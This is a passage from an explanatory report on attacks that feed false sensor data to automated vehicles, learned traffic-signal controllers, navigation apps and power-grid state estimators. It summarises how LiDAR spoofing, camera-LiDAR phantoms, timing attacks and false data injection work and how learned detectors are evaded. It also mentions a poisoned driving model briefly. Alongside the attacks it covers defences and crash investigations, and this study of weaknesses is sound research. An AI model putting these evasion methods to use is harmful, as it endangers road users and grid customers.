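| Tall buildings | 9.0 m | 7.0 m |
| Low city buildings | 23.9 m | 7.1 m |
| Rural road with a cottage | 13.4 m | 12.3 m |
| Rural road with two poles | 8.7 m | 8.7 m |

The motion sensors helped greatly in one scene and hardly at all in another. A speed reading of zero contradicts a sliding position but does not show where the car is, so the filter keeps correcting its position towards the LiDAR result. Autoware also rejects a position if the scan fits the map too poorly. In the tests without motion sensors, this check limited the error, but the error still reached at least 8.7 metres.

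The 23.9-metre error would take about four minutes to build up at that speed, longer than most red lights last. An error of 7 metres, enough to put a car in the wrong lane, would take just over one minute. The simulated sensor was a VLP-16, on which researchers have had unusually precise control over false points. Nobody has yet shown the attack with real equipment. Tanaka and colleagues suggest matching separate parts of the scan and comparing the resulting positions, but they have not tested this defence.

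### When one sensor has a veto

Cameras and LiDARs work on different physical principles, so an attack on one may not affect the other. How much this helps depends on how the software combines their readings. Suppose each sensor independently misses 5% of real objects and reports an object in 1% of empty scenes.

| Rule for reporting an object | Real objects missed | False objects reported |
|---|---|---|
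| Both sensors must detect it | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.25% | 1.99% |

Requiring agreement is a strong defence against phantoms. It also lets an attacker hide a real object by disabling either sensor.

One of Autoware's methods for combining sensors can miss an object even when the camera detects it. The method groups LiDAR points into clusters, projects the clusters onto the camera image and keeps only those that sufficiently overlap an object the camera has detected. If an attack removes the LiDAR points, there is no cluster to match with the camera's detection. In a conference poster, *Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues simulated such an attack using removal rates from the 60 km/h road tests. The car hit a parked vehicle in all five runs with LiDAR alone and in all five with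 each of two camera-LiDAR configurations. This was a small test of one driving system, but the design explains why the camera did not help.

Other fusion systems also depend heavily on LiDAR. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who has compromised one sensor, for example through a malicious component, but cannot access the car's main computer. Attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety because the fusion system relied on LiDAR for 3D information. Attacks on the LiDAR led to emergency braking and collisions in simulation. The result does not apply to cars without LiDAR, such as Tesla's, which get most of their 3D information from cameras.

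Basic checks on the LiDAR's data packets offer limited protection against such an attacker. They can verify that a scan has a plausible number of points, that packets arrive at regular intervals and that two echoes from one pulse are in the right order. False distances can pass all these checks if the attacker keeps to the packet format.

However, Hallyburton and colleagues reduced the success rate of phantom-object attacks to below 20% by adding a monitor that checks for disagreement between the sensors. Tracking objects separately in the camera and LiDAR data before combining the tracks reduced the rate of safety-critical incidents to below 5% for every attack they tested. With this second method, the camera can report an object that is missing from the LiDAR data, instead of only confirming or rejecting what the LiDAR has found.

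### Genuine data from the wrong moment

Fusion also requires sensor data from the same moment. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues describe the DejaVu attack, which makes the fusion software combine a current camera image with an old LiDAR scan, or the reverse. The attacker can disturb the car's clocks, put false timestamps on genuine data, or impersonate a sensor and resend its earlier data as new. Checks on the content of the data are unlikely to detect the attack, because every image and scan is real.

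Delaying the LiDAR by one frame reduced the average precision of car detection by up to 88.5%. Strict scoring may explain part of this drop. At ten scans a second, a car moving at 36 km/h travels one metre between frames. If a detector places a 4-metre car one metre too far back, the detected and true outlines share 60% of their combined area. The KITTI benchmark, one of the two datasets in the study, normally requires 70% for cars, so the detection counts as a failure even though the detector found the car.

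Detection was much less sensitive to camera delays, consistent with the other evidence that it relies on LiDAR. But tracking, which links detections of the same object over time, depended more on the camera. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced a standard measure of tracking accuracy for cars by 73%. An attack on the camera can therefore disrupt tracking even when the detector relies mainly on LiDAR.

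Shahriar and colleagues demonstrated the timing attack on a laboratory network of the type used in cars and showed its effects on driving in a simulator. The attack is much harder to carry out than pointing a laser from the roadside, because the attacker needs access to the car's internal network, whether through a diagnostic port, a remote software flaw or a compromised supplier.

### Making the camera and LiDAR agree

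An attacker who can deceive both sensors can make them agree on a false reading instead of exploiting a disagreement between them. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes projecting an infrared pattern for the camera while injecting a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data. Both signals then indicate the same false object in the same place, much as adding Hc to the readings makes different grid meters indicate the same false state.

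The researchers tested the idea on 400 scenes from KITTI, placing a false car in half and a false pedestrian in the other half, 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector reported 342 of the 400 false objects, or 85.5%. It reported 88% of the false cars and 83% of the false pedestrians, though its average confidence for the pedestrians was only 0.56, just above the 0.5 needed to count as a success.

Khan and Hasan inserted the image patches and LiDAR points directly into the recordings, without using a laser or projector, so the result shows what could happen if both physical attacks worked perfectly. It also doesn't show how much the camera patch contributed. The detector was based on PointPillars, which normally uses only LiDAR, and in the earlier nine-LiDAR study, PointPillars models detected a false car from LiDAR points alone.

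Aligning the two signals on a road would be difficult. A camera maps an object X metres to the side and Z metres ahead to a horizontal image position of

u = u₀ + f × X / Z

where u₀ is the image centre and f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 720, an error of half a metre at a distance of 30 metres moves the object by 12 pixels, which is about the full width of a pedestrian half a metre wide. The attacker must estimate how the camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other, keep both signals aligned as the car moves and deliver them within the same fusion cycle, which lasts roughly a tenth of a second. Strong sunlight can also weaken the infrared pattern.

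Sensor fusion makes an attack harder and more expensive, but it can't guarantee that the system will reject a false object. Research on attacks against vehicle perception has moved from single sensors to the connections between them, but most of the evidence comes from simulation or short tests. Researchers have hidden a pedestrian from a LiDAR on a car moving at 60 km/h, but they haven't demonstrated most coordinated camera-LiDAR attacks with real hardware on a moving car. Few defences check whether the sensors' readings are consistent with each other.

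### What learned detectors add

The residual test checks whether readings fit some possible state of the grid. A learned detector can also check whether that state is normal. Hoque and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in how variables change together, to estimated states from normal operation. For the 14-bus grid, they kept six patterns to describe 27 state variables. The detector measures how far a new estimate is from the closest state these patterns can produce, so a slowly growing error becomes visible once it is large enough.

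The table compares this detector with one that forecasts the next estimate from the recent trend and adds up its forecast errors. It shows the share of attacks each detected when both were set to cause false alarms in about 5% of normal sequences.

| Growth of the false angle per step | Forecast, 14 buses | Learned patterns, 14 buses | Forecast, 118 buses | Learned patterns, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
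| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The forecasting detector adapts to a slow attack as if it were an ordinary trend. The learned patterns work much better, but on the larger grid they still miss about half of the slowest attacks. An attacker who spreads the error over many buses in a normal-looking pattern could also evade them. A rare but genuine condition, such as an unusual combination of line failures, might falsely trigger an alarm for the same reason that an attack triggers one.

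Some AI-generated attacks are detectable because the false readings contain too little noise. A network trained to minimize the average squared error in reproducing measurements tends to leave out random meter noise, which it cannot predict. Liu, Wu and Liu found that the median J on the 14-bus grid was 40.2 for normal readings and between 1.9 and 10.0 for three kinds of AI-generated attack. The standard test flags only large values, so it detected at most 5% of the attacks. Adding an alarm for unusually small values raised detection to 89–99% across two grids, with about 4% false alarms.

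This simple change beat several learned detectors. A neural network trained to recognise the older type of attack detected none of the AI-generated ones, and standard anomaly detectors did little better than chance because they scored very small residuals as especially normal. But the two-sided test's detection rate fell to 70% when noise was correlated between meters, and the study did not include attackers who adapt, for example by adding realistic noise. The test also cannot detect the original attack, which adds Hc to genuine readings and therefore preserves their noise.

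An attacker may not need to know H in detail either. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) trained a neural network on past readings to generate false ones. They built the general form of the power-flow equations into it, but not the properties of the individual lines. With detectors set to flag 5% of normal data, 95.1% of the false readings passed the standard residual test, and 96.9% passed a learned detector, which flags readings that it reconstructs poorly. Genuine readings would be expected to pass at about the same rate.

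The attack was less successful when the attacker had fewer past readings, and far less successful when the attacker controlled too few meters. Xiao and Weng tested only for errors that were too large, so a two-sided test might catch some of their false data.

Attacks can also be missed because they barely change the readings. For some errors c in the estimated state, Hc is close to zero even when c is large. If a meter's reading changes by 0.01 for each degree of error, a 5-degree error changes it by only 0.05, which noise can hide. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning which combinations of readings normally stay near zero and watching for an increase. In simulations, this method detected small attacks that several other learned detectors missed. An attack of exactly Hc would not change these combinations if they were learned perfectly,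 so the method probably detects departures from the grid's usual behaviour rather than violations of its equations.

Attackers can also evade learned detectors by testing false data against them. Hoque and colleagues trained a detector on physically consistent attacks, then searched for versions it would miss, which reduced its detection rate to 26%. Adding such versions to the training data raised the rate to 53% but slightly reduced normal accuracy.

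Training cannot make up for information that a detector never receives. In recordings of real grid-control traffic, a detector that used only network features, such as message types and timing, caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports but only 11% of those that changed a value. The detector did not read the part of the message that contained the false value.

Test results can also make these detectors look better than they are. When Hoque and colleagues shuffled another set of recordings before dividing them into training and test data, their detector scored 0.96 out of 1. When they trained it on the first three quarters of each recording and tested it on the last quarter, it scored 0.80. Shuffling had put almost identical neighbouring moments in both sets. Even the lower score may be too high, because each type of attack came from a separate recording, so the detector could have learned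 to recognise the recordings instead of the attacks.

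## How sensor errors become crashes in automated vehicles

Even a false reading that passes every check can hurt someone only if it changes how the car moves. Much of the attack research shows that a detector gave a wrong answer but doesn't follow the error through to the car's motion. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) treat a wrong answer as a model-level failure. A system-level failure occurs only when the vehicle violates its safety or functional requirements, for instance by hitting something. Their search for attacks with system-level results returned 9,748 papers. They filtered these by venue to 1,125, from which three reviewers selected 21.

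According to one study, some attacks that work on a model fail on the vehicle because their designers ignored its physical properties, such as how hard it can brake, how fast it can steer and where its sensors sit. The timing of errors also matters. If a detector misses a stop sign in three frames out of thirty, the car may still stop in the right place.

### Following an error through the car

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. It maps each attack's route from the sensor to the physical result as a System Error Propagation Graph. Each node is an attack (such as a laser aimed at the LiDAR), an error in a component (such as a detected object that does not exist) or a physical impact (such as a collision). Each link has a condition that must hold for the error to pass. To represent sensor fusion, several nodes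 can feed into one link. For example, errors from the camera and the LiDAR can feed into the same link, and the false reading passes only if it dominates the combined result.

Whether a condition holds depends mainly on four attributes of the error.

| Attribute | At one extreme | At the other |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker cannot control the error | The attacker controls it reliably |
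| Continuity | The error lasts a single frame | The error appears in every frame |
| Intensity | The error looks like an ordinary fault | The error goes well beyond ordinary faults |
| Distance | The error is close enough to force an immediate response | The error is too far away to affect the car directly |

Two further attributes record whether the target vehicle is moving and whether the injected error changes over time.

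When one error causes another, the second usually has the same attributes, such as continuity and distance from the car, but some components change them. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames is rated medium at most for continuity, but tracking can raise the rating to high because a tracker bridges short gaps. Prediction can turn an error at medium distance into one close to the car. An error can lead to hard braking or a collision only if the car is moving and the error is close to it.

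The quality of each graph depends on the judgement of two experts, who each drew a version by hand and then reconciled the two. Fifteen security researchers then checked graphs of papers that they had written or knew well. On each of six measures of correctness, at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represented uncertainty. The links have no probabilities, so a graph can show a possible route to a crash but not how often a car would crash.

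### A ghost vehicle

In the review's worked example, an attacker uses false laser pulses to make a car brake hard for a vehicle that isn't there. In the direct version of the attack, the false points produce a LiDAR detection, which passes through sensor fusion and causes the car to brake. The braking step fails in practice because the false vehicle has to be close, and the attacker would have to imitate the dense cloud of points that a real car a few metres away returns across a wide angle. Zhang and colleagues consider false objects within 5 metres still difficult to create against modern LiDARs and robust detectors.

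The longer route starts with a more distant vehicle that moves from frame to frame. The tracker assigns it a path and a speed, the predictor extends the path into the future, and the planner brakes for the vehicle's predicted position.

Suppose the false vehicle is 25 metres ahead in the next lane, drifting towards the real car's lane at 1 metre per second and travelling 5 metres per second slower than the real car. A predictor that forecasts positions three seconds later will place it only 10 metres ahead and 3 metres further across, most of the way into the real car's lane. The planner may then brake hard while the false points are still 25 metres away.

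The sideways drift in this example is 10 centimetres per scan, at ten scans a second. In the nine-LiDAR study, false shapes on the sensor easiest to spoof shifted by about 35 centimetres between frames, which could register in a tracker as a speed of 3.5 metres per second. Averaging over several frames would reduce this jitter, but it would also slow the tracker's response to the movement the attacker is faking. Zhang and colleagues believe that existing spoofing techniques can sustain the false vehicle for long enough, but they derived the attack from published results and did not demonstrate it on a road.

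### Where attacks lose their force

Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review were tested on a system with sensor fusion. For the other 55, success against one sensor does not show whether a second sensor would have corrected the error. Fusion is an obvious obstacle to such attacks, although it does not always help, as the Autoware simulations with a working camera showed.

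Many attacks also require more precision than a roadside attacker would have. Researchers often optimise a false point cloud or printed pattern on a computer, with full knowledge of the target model, but on the road, weather, aim and the car's movement change what the sensor records. One attack in the review spoofs satellite signals to distort a LiDAR scan, but calculating the right distortion requires the target's LiDAR data, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have.

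Lasting effects are harder to achieve than momentary ones. Trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection, so an attacker has to hide an object in many consecutive frames. In an earlier study of attacks on trajectory prediction, sustaining the error over six frames was much harder than producing it in one.

The software used in experiments can also be too simple. Researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a self-driving system, but Apollo contains more than these three parts. Earlier attacks targeted a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also smooths trajectories before prediction and may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. In one physical demonstration, objects placed around a parked car caused a model to predict that the car would move, which led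 to unnecessary hard braking. Apollo would not have made a prediction for the parked car.

Other parts of the system can make a small error worse. In recorded scenes from nuScenes, Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the predictor to use. The system therefore had no forecast for the car, even though the detector had never stopped detecting it. These experiments show individual cases and don't measure success rates, and the outcome depends on how a particular tracker handles label changes.

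### Missed obstacles

When a sensor error hides a real obstacle, the harm depends on how late the car begins to brake. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 20 metres once the brakes are on. Each second of missed detection adds 16.7 metres.

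The table applies this to an obstacle 30 metres away. It assumes that the brakes reach full force at once.

| Delay before braking | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | Stops 10 m short |
| 0.5 s | 21.7 m | Stops 2 m short |
| 1 s | 13.3 m | Hits at 34 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 5 m | Hits at 52 km/h |
| 2 s | None | Hits at 60 km/h without braking |

Detecting a pedestrian half a second late makes almost no difference to the outcome, but a further half-second turns a stop into a serious collision. An attack can therefore cause a collision without hiding the pedestrian all the way to impact. In the 60 km/h road tests, the attack on the Livox Horizon LiDAR hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 metres away. The detector still missed the pedestrian in 85% of frames over the last 20 metres, which the car covers in 1.2 seconds. At ten scans a second,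 the detector would find the pedestrian about twice in that distance, which is probably too few times and certainly too late for the LiDAR alone to prevent a collision.

### Phantom stops

When an automated vehicle brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, it puts the vehicle behind at risk. Suppose two cars travel at 60 km/h, one second (16.7 metres) apart, and both can brake at 7 m/s². If the first car brakes and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car covers 25 metres before it starts to slow down. That is 8.3 metres more than the gap, so it hits the first car at a relative speed of about 38 km/h.

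This calculation assumes that the first car brakes to a halt. If the phantom disappears and the car stops braking, the gap shrinks by

lost gap = a × T × r

where T is how long the first car brakes and r is the reaction time of the driver behind, who brakes equally hard for equally long. One second of braking costs 10.5 metres and leaves about 6 metres between the cars. A collision requires about 1.6 seconds of hard braking, or 16 frames at ten frames a second. A phantom that flickers for two or three frames would frighten the occupants but probably not cause a crash, provided the software releases the brakes promptly.

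The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated unexpected braking in Tesla cars and closed the inquiry in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary false braking, which may be brief and may leave the driver behind enough room, but it provides little evidence about the danger of a phantom obstacle that an attacker keeps in place on a busy road.

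### A wrong position

An error in a car's estimate of its own position can cause it to steer out of its lane even if the car detects every object correctly. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the estimated position drifts sideways by 10 centimetres a second and the car steers to correct the apparent drift, its wheels reach the lane marking after eight seconds.

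False satellite signals alone usually have limited influence, because the car also uses motion sensors, LiDAR or cameras to locate itself. One attack in the review overcomes this by exploiting moments when the car gives more weight to the satellite position than to data from more reliable sensors. The false position has to drift slowly and without interruption, which Zhang and colleagues consider the main difficulty.

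An error in the car's estimated position also distorts its estimates of how other road users are moving, because it uses its own position to place them on the map. In another nuScenes experiment, the researchers moved the car's estimated position by less than a metre. The predictor then showed another vehicle about to accelerate towards the car, although detection and tracking were working normally. A planner could brake or swerve in response.

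### Misread signs

Many cars on sale already recognise traffic signs, so researchers can test sign attacks on finished products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper from the 2025 NDSS security conference, reports the first large-scale measurement of such attacks on commercial systems. Some published attacks succeeded 100% of the time against particular functions of particular systems, but they did not generalise to others, and overall success rates were much lower than expected. The same was true of an attack that had reportedly fooled a commercial system in 2022.

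One likely reason is a feature that the researchers had not expected to find. Commercial systems commonly remember a sign by its location, so a sign that the camera recognises once can stay in memory when later frames miss it. To hide the sign completely, an attack has to work every time. If it succeeds in each frame with probability p and the frames are independent, then over n frames

chance of hiding the sign throughout = pⁿ

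If an attack succeeds on 90% of frames and each frame is independent, it has only a 12% chance of succeeding on all 20 frames in a sequence. A laboratory test on single images would still show a 90% success rate. Real frames are not independent, because a sticker that works from one angle probably works from a slightly different one too, so the true chance of succeeding on all 20 could be considerably higher.

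Memory can also help an attacker who wants the car to recognise a sign that isn't there. If the system recognises a false speed limit in 10% of frames and one recognition is enough, the attack has an 88% chance of succeeding over 20 independent frames. Requiring several recognitions before storing a sign can reduce this risk, but the system will then react later to real signs.

A misread sign leads to a crash only in certain circumstances. Zhang and colleagues note that sign attacks affect the car's plan only if the car has no stored map data that could contradict the camera. Even then, a car that ignores a stop sign at an empty junction breaks the law but injures nobody. Most studies use stop signs because the danger is easy to see, and the effects of misreading other signs are less explored.

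### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The clearest evidence from the road concerns cameras degraded by weather or sunlight. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, perceives the road only through cameras. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the system in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, it had counted nine incidents, which killed one person and injured another (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

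NHTSA suspects a defect in the software that should detect when a camera's view is impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

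A late warning at highway speed can leave a driver too little room to stop. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 metres before braking and another 55 metres while braking at 7 m/s². To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver needs a warning at least 97 metres away, or about 3.5 seconds at that speed. An inattentive driver needs longer. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

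Tesla began working on an improved version of the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had installed the updated system or in which cars.

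NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and that the agency is examining six more incidents. An engineering analysis is normally the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. It usually takes up to 18 months, so this one could run until September 2027.

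In July, NHTSA asked Tesla when the view was first obstructed, when the software recognized the obstruction and when, if at all, it alerted the driver. It also asked for material behind an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The title suggests that some people at Tesla thought radar was beneficial, but NHTSA has not concluded that radar would have prevented these crashes.

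Tesla asked for more time on eight of the questions, including those about the individual crashes and the radar document. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those answers from 12 August to 23 September. In early December 2026 the inquiry still appeared to be open, with no recall.

### Was anyone attacking the sensors?

None of these investigations attributes a crash to a deliberate sensor attack. In the Tesla cases, NHTSA cites ordinary glare, fog and airborne dust.

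Public records would not necessarily reveal a crash caused by corrupted sensor data. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much anyone can learn from redacted federal crash records. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. An investigator would also need the right sensor data. A saved camera image might show a bright light in the lens, but LiDAR logs usually don't include the raw pulses.

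When recordings are incomplete, a failed search for an attacker is weaker evidence that there was no attack. Still, glare is common and aiming a laser at a moving car is difficult, so an unexplained missed obstacle is much more likely to have an ordinary cause.

### One model from sensor to steering

The error propagation graph assumes separate modules for detection, tracking, prediction and planning. Zhang and colleagues leave out end-to-end driving, in which a single model maps sensor inputs directly to control actions. Some of the graph's conditions have no clear equivalent in such a model. For example, if the software keeps no explicit list of tracked objects, an engineer cannot check whether a tracker would keep following an object through a frame in which it was not detected.

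To measure how a sensor error spreads, engineers have to corrupt the sensor input and let the model drive, because each action changes what the sensors record next. Comparing the model's predicted paths with recorded ones can miss the danger. A model that steers 10 centimetres too far left each second may score well on every short clip, yet it will leave its lane if nothing corrects it.

In the *BadDreamer* experiments of 2026, the poisoned system never drove, and the fault came from training data rather than live sensors. The results therefore do not show how often a blinded or spoofed sensor would make an end-to-end model crash.

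Crash reports, by contrast, establish the outcome but often not the cause. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, as an end-to-end system. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). A dazzled camera could cause such a crash, but so could a model that handles stationary vehicles badly or a driver who relied too much on the software. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need the camera images, the model's outputs and a record of what the driver did in the last few seconds before impact.

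## What false readings do to traffic signals and power grids

A false reading at a traffic signal or in a grid control centre can affect everyone the system serves, whereas a phantom obstacle endangers one car and the traffic around it. The harm is usually less direct, because the controller takes an action that would be reasonable if the reading were true but can harm people under the actual conditions.

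### How a phantom queue buys green time

Saleh and colleagues trained their Cologne signal controller, which picks a phase every ten seconds, by rewarding it for shortening queues and waits. Serving a long queue usually brings a larger reward than serving a short one, so the trained controller tends to give green to whichever approach has many waiting cars according to the sensor readings.

Suppose two cars are waiting on the northern approach and eight on the eastern one. A controller that served the longest queue would give green to the east. If an attacker adds ten phantom cars to the northern count, the north appears to have twelve cars, so the controller gives it the green. The two real cars drive off, but ten seconds later the attacker reports ten phantoms again, so the queue never appears to clear. The controller has stopped learning by then, so the wasted green time does not change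 its behaviour.

The real controller uses sixteen numbers and follows no such simple rule, but the attack had the same effect on it. With up to ten phantom cars on each of the attacker's two lanes, the attacker's approach got 66% of the green time, up from 46%. The average wait rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three approaches and fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's. Across the network, the average wait rose from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds. This average covers more vehicles than the approach figures, so it can't be calculated from them. With up to twenty phantoms per lane, it reached 27.2 seconds.

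### What the attacker needs to know

In the main version of the attack, the attacker watches one approach to the intersection and the signal phases, trains a neural network to imitate the controller, and uses the copy to choose the false counts. This copy predicted the controller's choices with 79% accuracy, compared with 99% for a copy trained on all four approaches. Saleh and colleagues compared attackers using either copy with attackers who knew much less or much more. The figures below are for ten phantom cars per lane or the equivalent.

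| Attacker | Average wait across the network |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 s |
| Adds a random number of cars, knows nothing | 9.8 s |
| Always reports the maximum, knows nothing | 17.5 s |
| Uses a copy trained on one approach | 15.4 s |
| Uses a copy trained on all approaches | 16.7 s |
| Knows the controller's weights, can only add cars on one approach | 17.0 s |
| Knows the weights, can change all sixteen numbers up or down | 56.4 s |

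Knowing the controller's weights gave the attacker almost no advantage over always reporting the maximum. An attacker who can only add cars does best by adding as many as possible, so the limit on phantom cars determines most of the damage. The 56-second attacker gets around that limit by also falsifying the other approaches' reports, which someone at the roadside could not realistically do.

Random inflation may have done less harm simply because it added fewer cars. If the random numbers were spread evenly between zero and the limit, they averaged half the limit. When the researchers doubled the limit to twenty cars, random inflation caused a 16.2-second wait, close to the wait caused by always reporting ten.

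Keeping the model secret is therefore a weak defence, and the open reporting channel matters more than the attacker's skill. An attacker with valid credentials can also get past cryptographic signatures. One compromised device is enough if it can report the queue for a whole approach, but if the software counts messages from individual cars, the attacker needs a separate identity for each phantom car.

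### Limits of the Cologne result

The controller behind these figures was among the more vulnerable ones. When Saleh and colleagues trained five others in the same way, the attack roughly doubled their average wait, from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, instead of tripling it. The attack also worked when traffic was 20% lighter or heavier. But the study tested only one type of controller at one simulated junction, and nothing checked whether the reports were plausible. A limit on how fast a queue can grow would flag ten cars that appear at once, though an attacker could add them gradually.

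A fixed timing plan produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds with no attack. The learned controller kept the average wait shorter than that even with twenty phantom vehicles per lane. A better fixed plan might narrow the gap, but based on these results, a city that gave up the learned controller to avoid this attack would make its drivers wait longer every day.

### False travel times and real traffic jams

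An attacker can influence far more drivers through a navigation app than through one junction, because the app recommends routes to many people at once. These apps estimate the travel time on each road partly from users' phones. In 2020, someone pulled a cart carrying 99 phones slowly along a street, which led Google Maps to show heavy congestion and route drivers elsewhere. The phones really were moving slowly, but Google Maps mistakenly treated each one as a car.

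Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, simulated attackers who add false delays to roads. The true travel time on a road is

travel time = f × (1 + b × (n / c)^p)

where f is the time on an empty road, n is the number of vehicles and c is the road's capacity. The constants b and p set how fast congestion builds, and common values are 0.15 and 4. At each junction, a driver picks the next road with a probability proportional to

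e^(−θ × reported time to the destination)

so a larger θ means that drivers follow the reported times more closely.

Suppose 2,000 drivers can choose between two routes, each of which takes 10 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 1,000 vehicles. If they split evenly, everyone takes 11.5 minutes. If θ, the drivers' sensitivity to differences in travel time, is 0.5 per minute, a false delay of 4.4 minutes on one route sends 90% of them to the other. That route then takes about 26 minutes, and the average trip takes 24. The app also receives the true delay on the crowded route, which pushes later drivers back to the quieter one. To keep them away, the attacker has to keep increasing the false delay, which makes it easier to notice.

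Eghtesad and colleagues alternately trained an attacker and a detector against each other, so the detector faced attacks designed to evade it. A correct alarm ended the attack, and a false alarm carried a penalty. In three small road networks, including a 24-junction model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, the detector did 4% to 34% better than the best alternative. How much delay remained is unclear, because the detector is reported to limit the extra travel time by 24% to 38% in the results section but to 34% in the conclusion.

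Detection is easier in the simulation than it would be on real streets, because the number of vehicles on each route varied by only 0.05% between runs. In any real city, accidents and football matches cause unusual travel times even without an attack. But the simulation also makes attacks easier, because the attacker can see every vehicle's position and destination and alter the reported travel time on any road.

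A successful attack also creates accurate data. If false reports divert enough drivers to jam a second route, phones in that jam will report it correctly. Deleting the false reports afterwards would leave the accurate ones in place, and a forecasting model could learn from traffic that the attacker caused.

### Wrong inputs to dispatch

A grid control centre uses its estimate of the grid's condition to decide how much each power station should produce. This step, called dispatch, is usually a conventional optimisation and not a learned model:

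minimise the cost of generation and of disconnecting customers

subject to: generation = demand, and flow on each line ≤ its limit

False meter readings change the demand and flows in these constraints, so the software finds the cheapest solution for conditions that differ from those on the grid. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) explains that the readings can either show false congestion or hide real congestion. False congestion raises costs, while hidden congestion can overload lines and damage equipment.

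For example, a power line with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW) might carry 95 MW of cheap power into a town. If false readings make 30 MW of demand from elsewhere appear to be in the town, the calculated flow is 125 MW. The operator then replaces 25 MW of the cheap power with local generation. If local power costs $40 more per megawatt-hour, the attack wastes $1,000 an hour. If the town has no spare generation, the software disconnects customers even though the line is not overloaded.

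Underestimating the power on a line is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the line carries 125 MW but the control centre calculates 95, the line overheats while the operator has no reason to act. Protective relays, which disconnect faulty or overloaded equipment, usually rely on measurements from the line itself. False data sent to the control centre does not trigger them directly, but the resulting overload can. Disconnecting the line shifts its power onto neighbouring lines, which can also fail in severe conditions.

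### The cost of a false load map

*Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security* (Verma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of false congestion on a simulated grid with 118 buses and 4,242 MW of demand. The simulated attacker changed the reported load at each location and the reported solar output by up to 50% each, while keeping both totals the same. This made nearly full lines appear overloaded. Solar sites are a convenient target because many are small and have no direct link to the control centre, whereas an operator can check a suspicious reading from a large power station with the plant's control room.

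At the worst time of day, the attack raised the cost of running the grid by 18%, from about $135,000 to $159,500 an hour. The software also disconnected 126 MW of demand, about 3% of the total. The table shows how the damage depended on what the attacker changed.

| False data | Extra cost per hour | Demand disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Solar output only, by up to 50% | $3,250 | 34 MW |
| Loads only, by up to 50%, at night | $8,700 | 76 MW |
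| Loads by up to 50%, solar by up to 25% | $15,300 | 101 MW |
| Loads and solar by up to 50% | $24,100 | 126 MW |
| Loads by up to 50%, solar by up to 75% | $40,200 | 235 MW |

Running a more expensive power station for an hour costs money but hurts nobody, whereas disconnecting homes can endanger people. At a typical average use of 1.2 kW per home, 126 MW would supply about 100,000 US homes, and some of the people in them depend on electric medical equipment or cooling.

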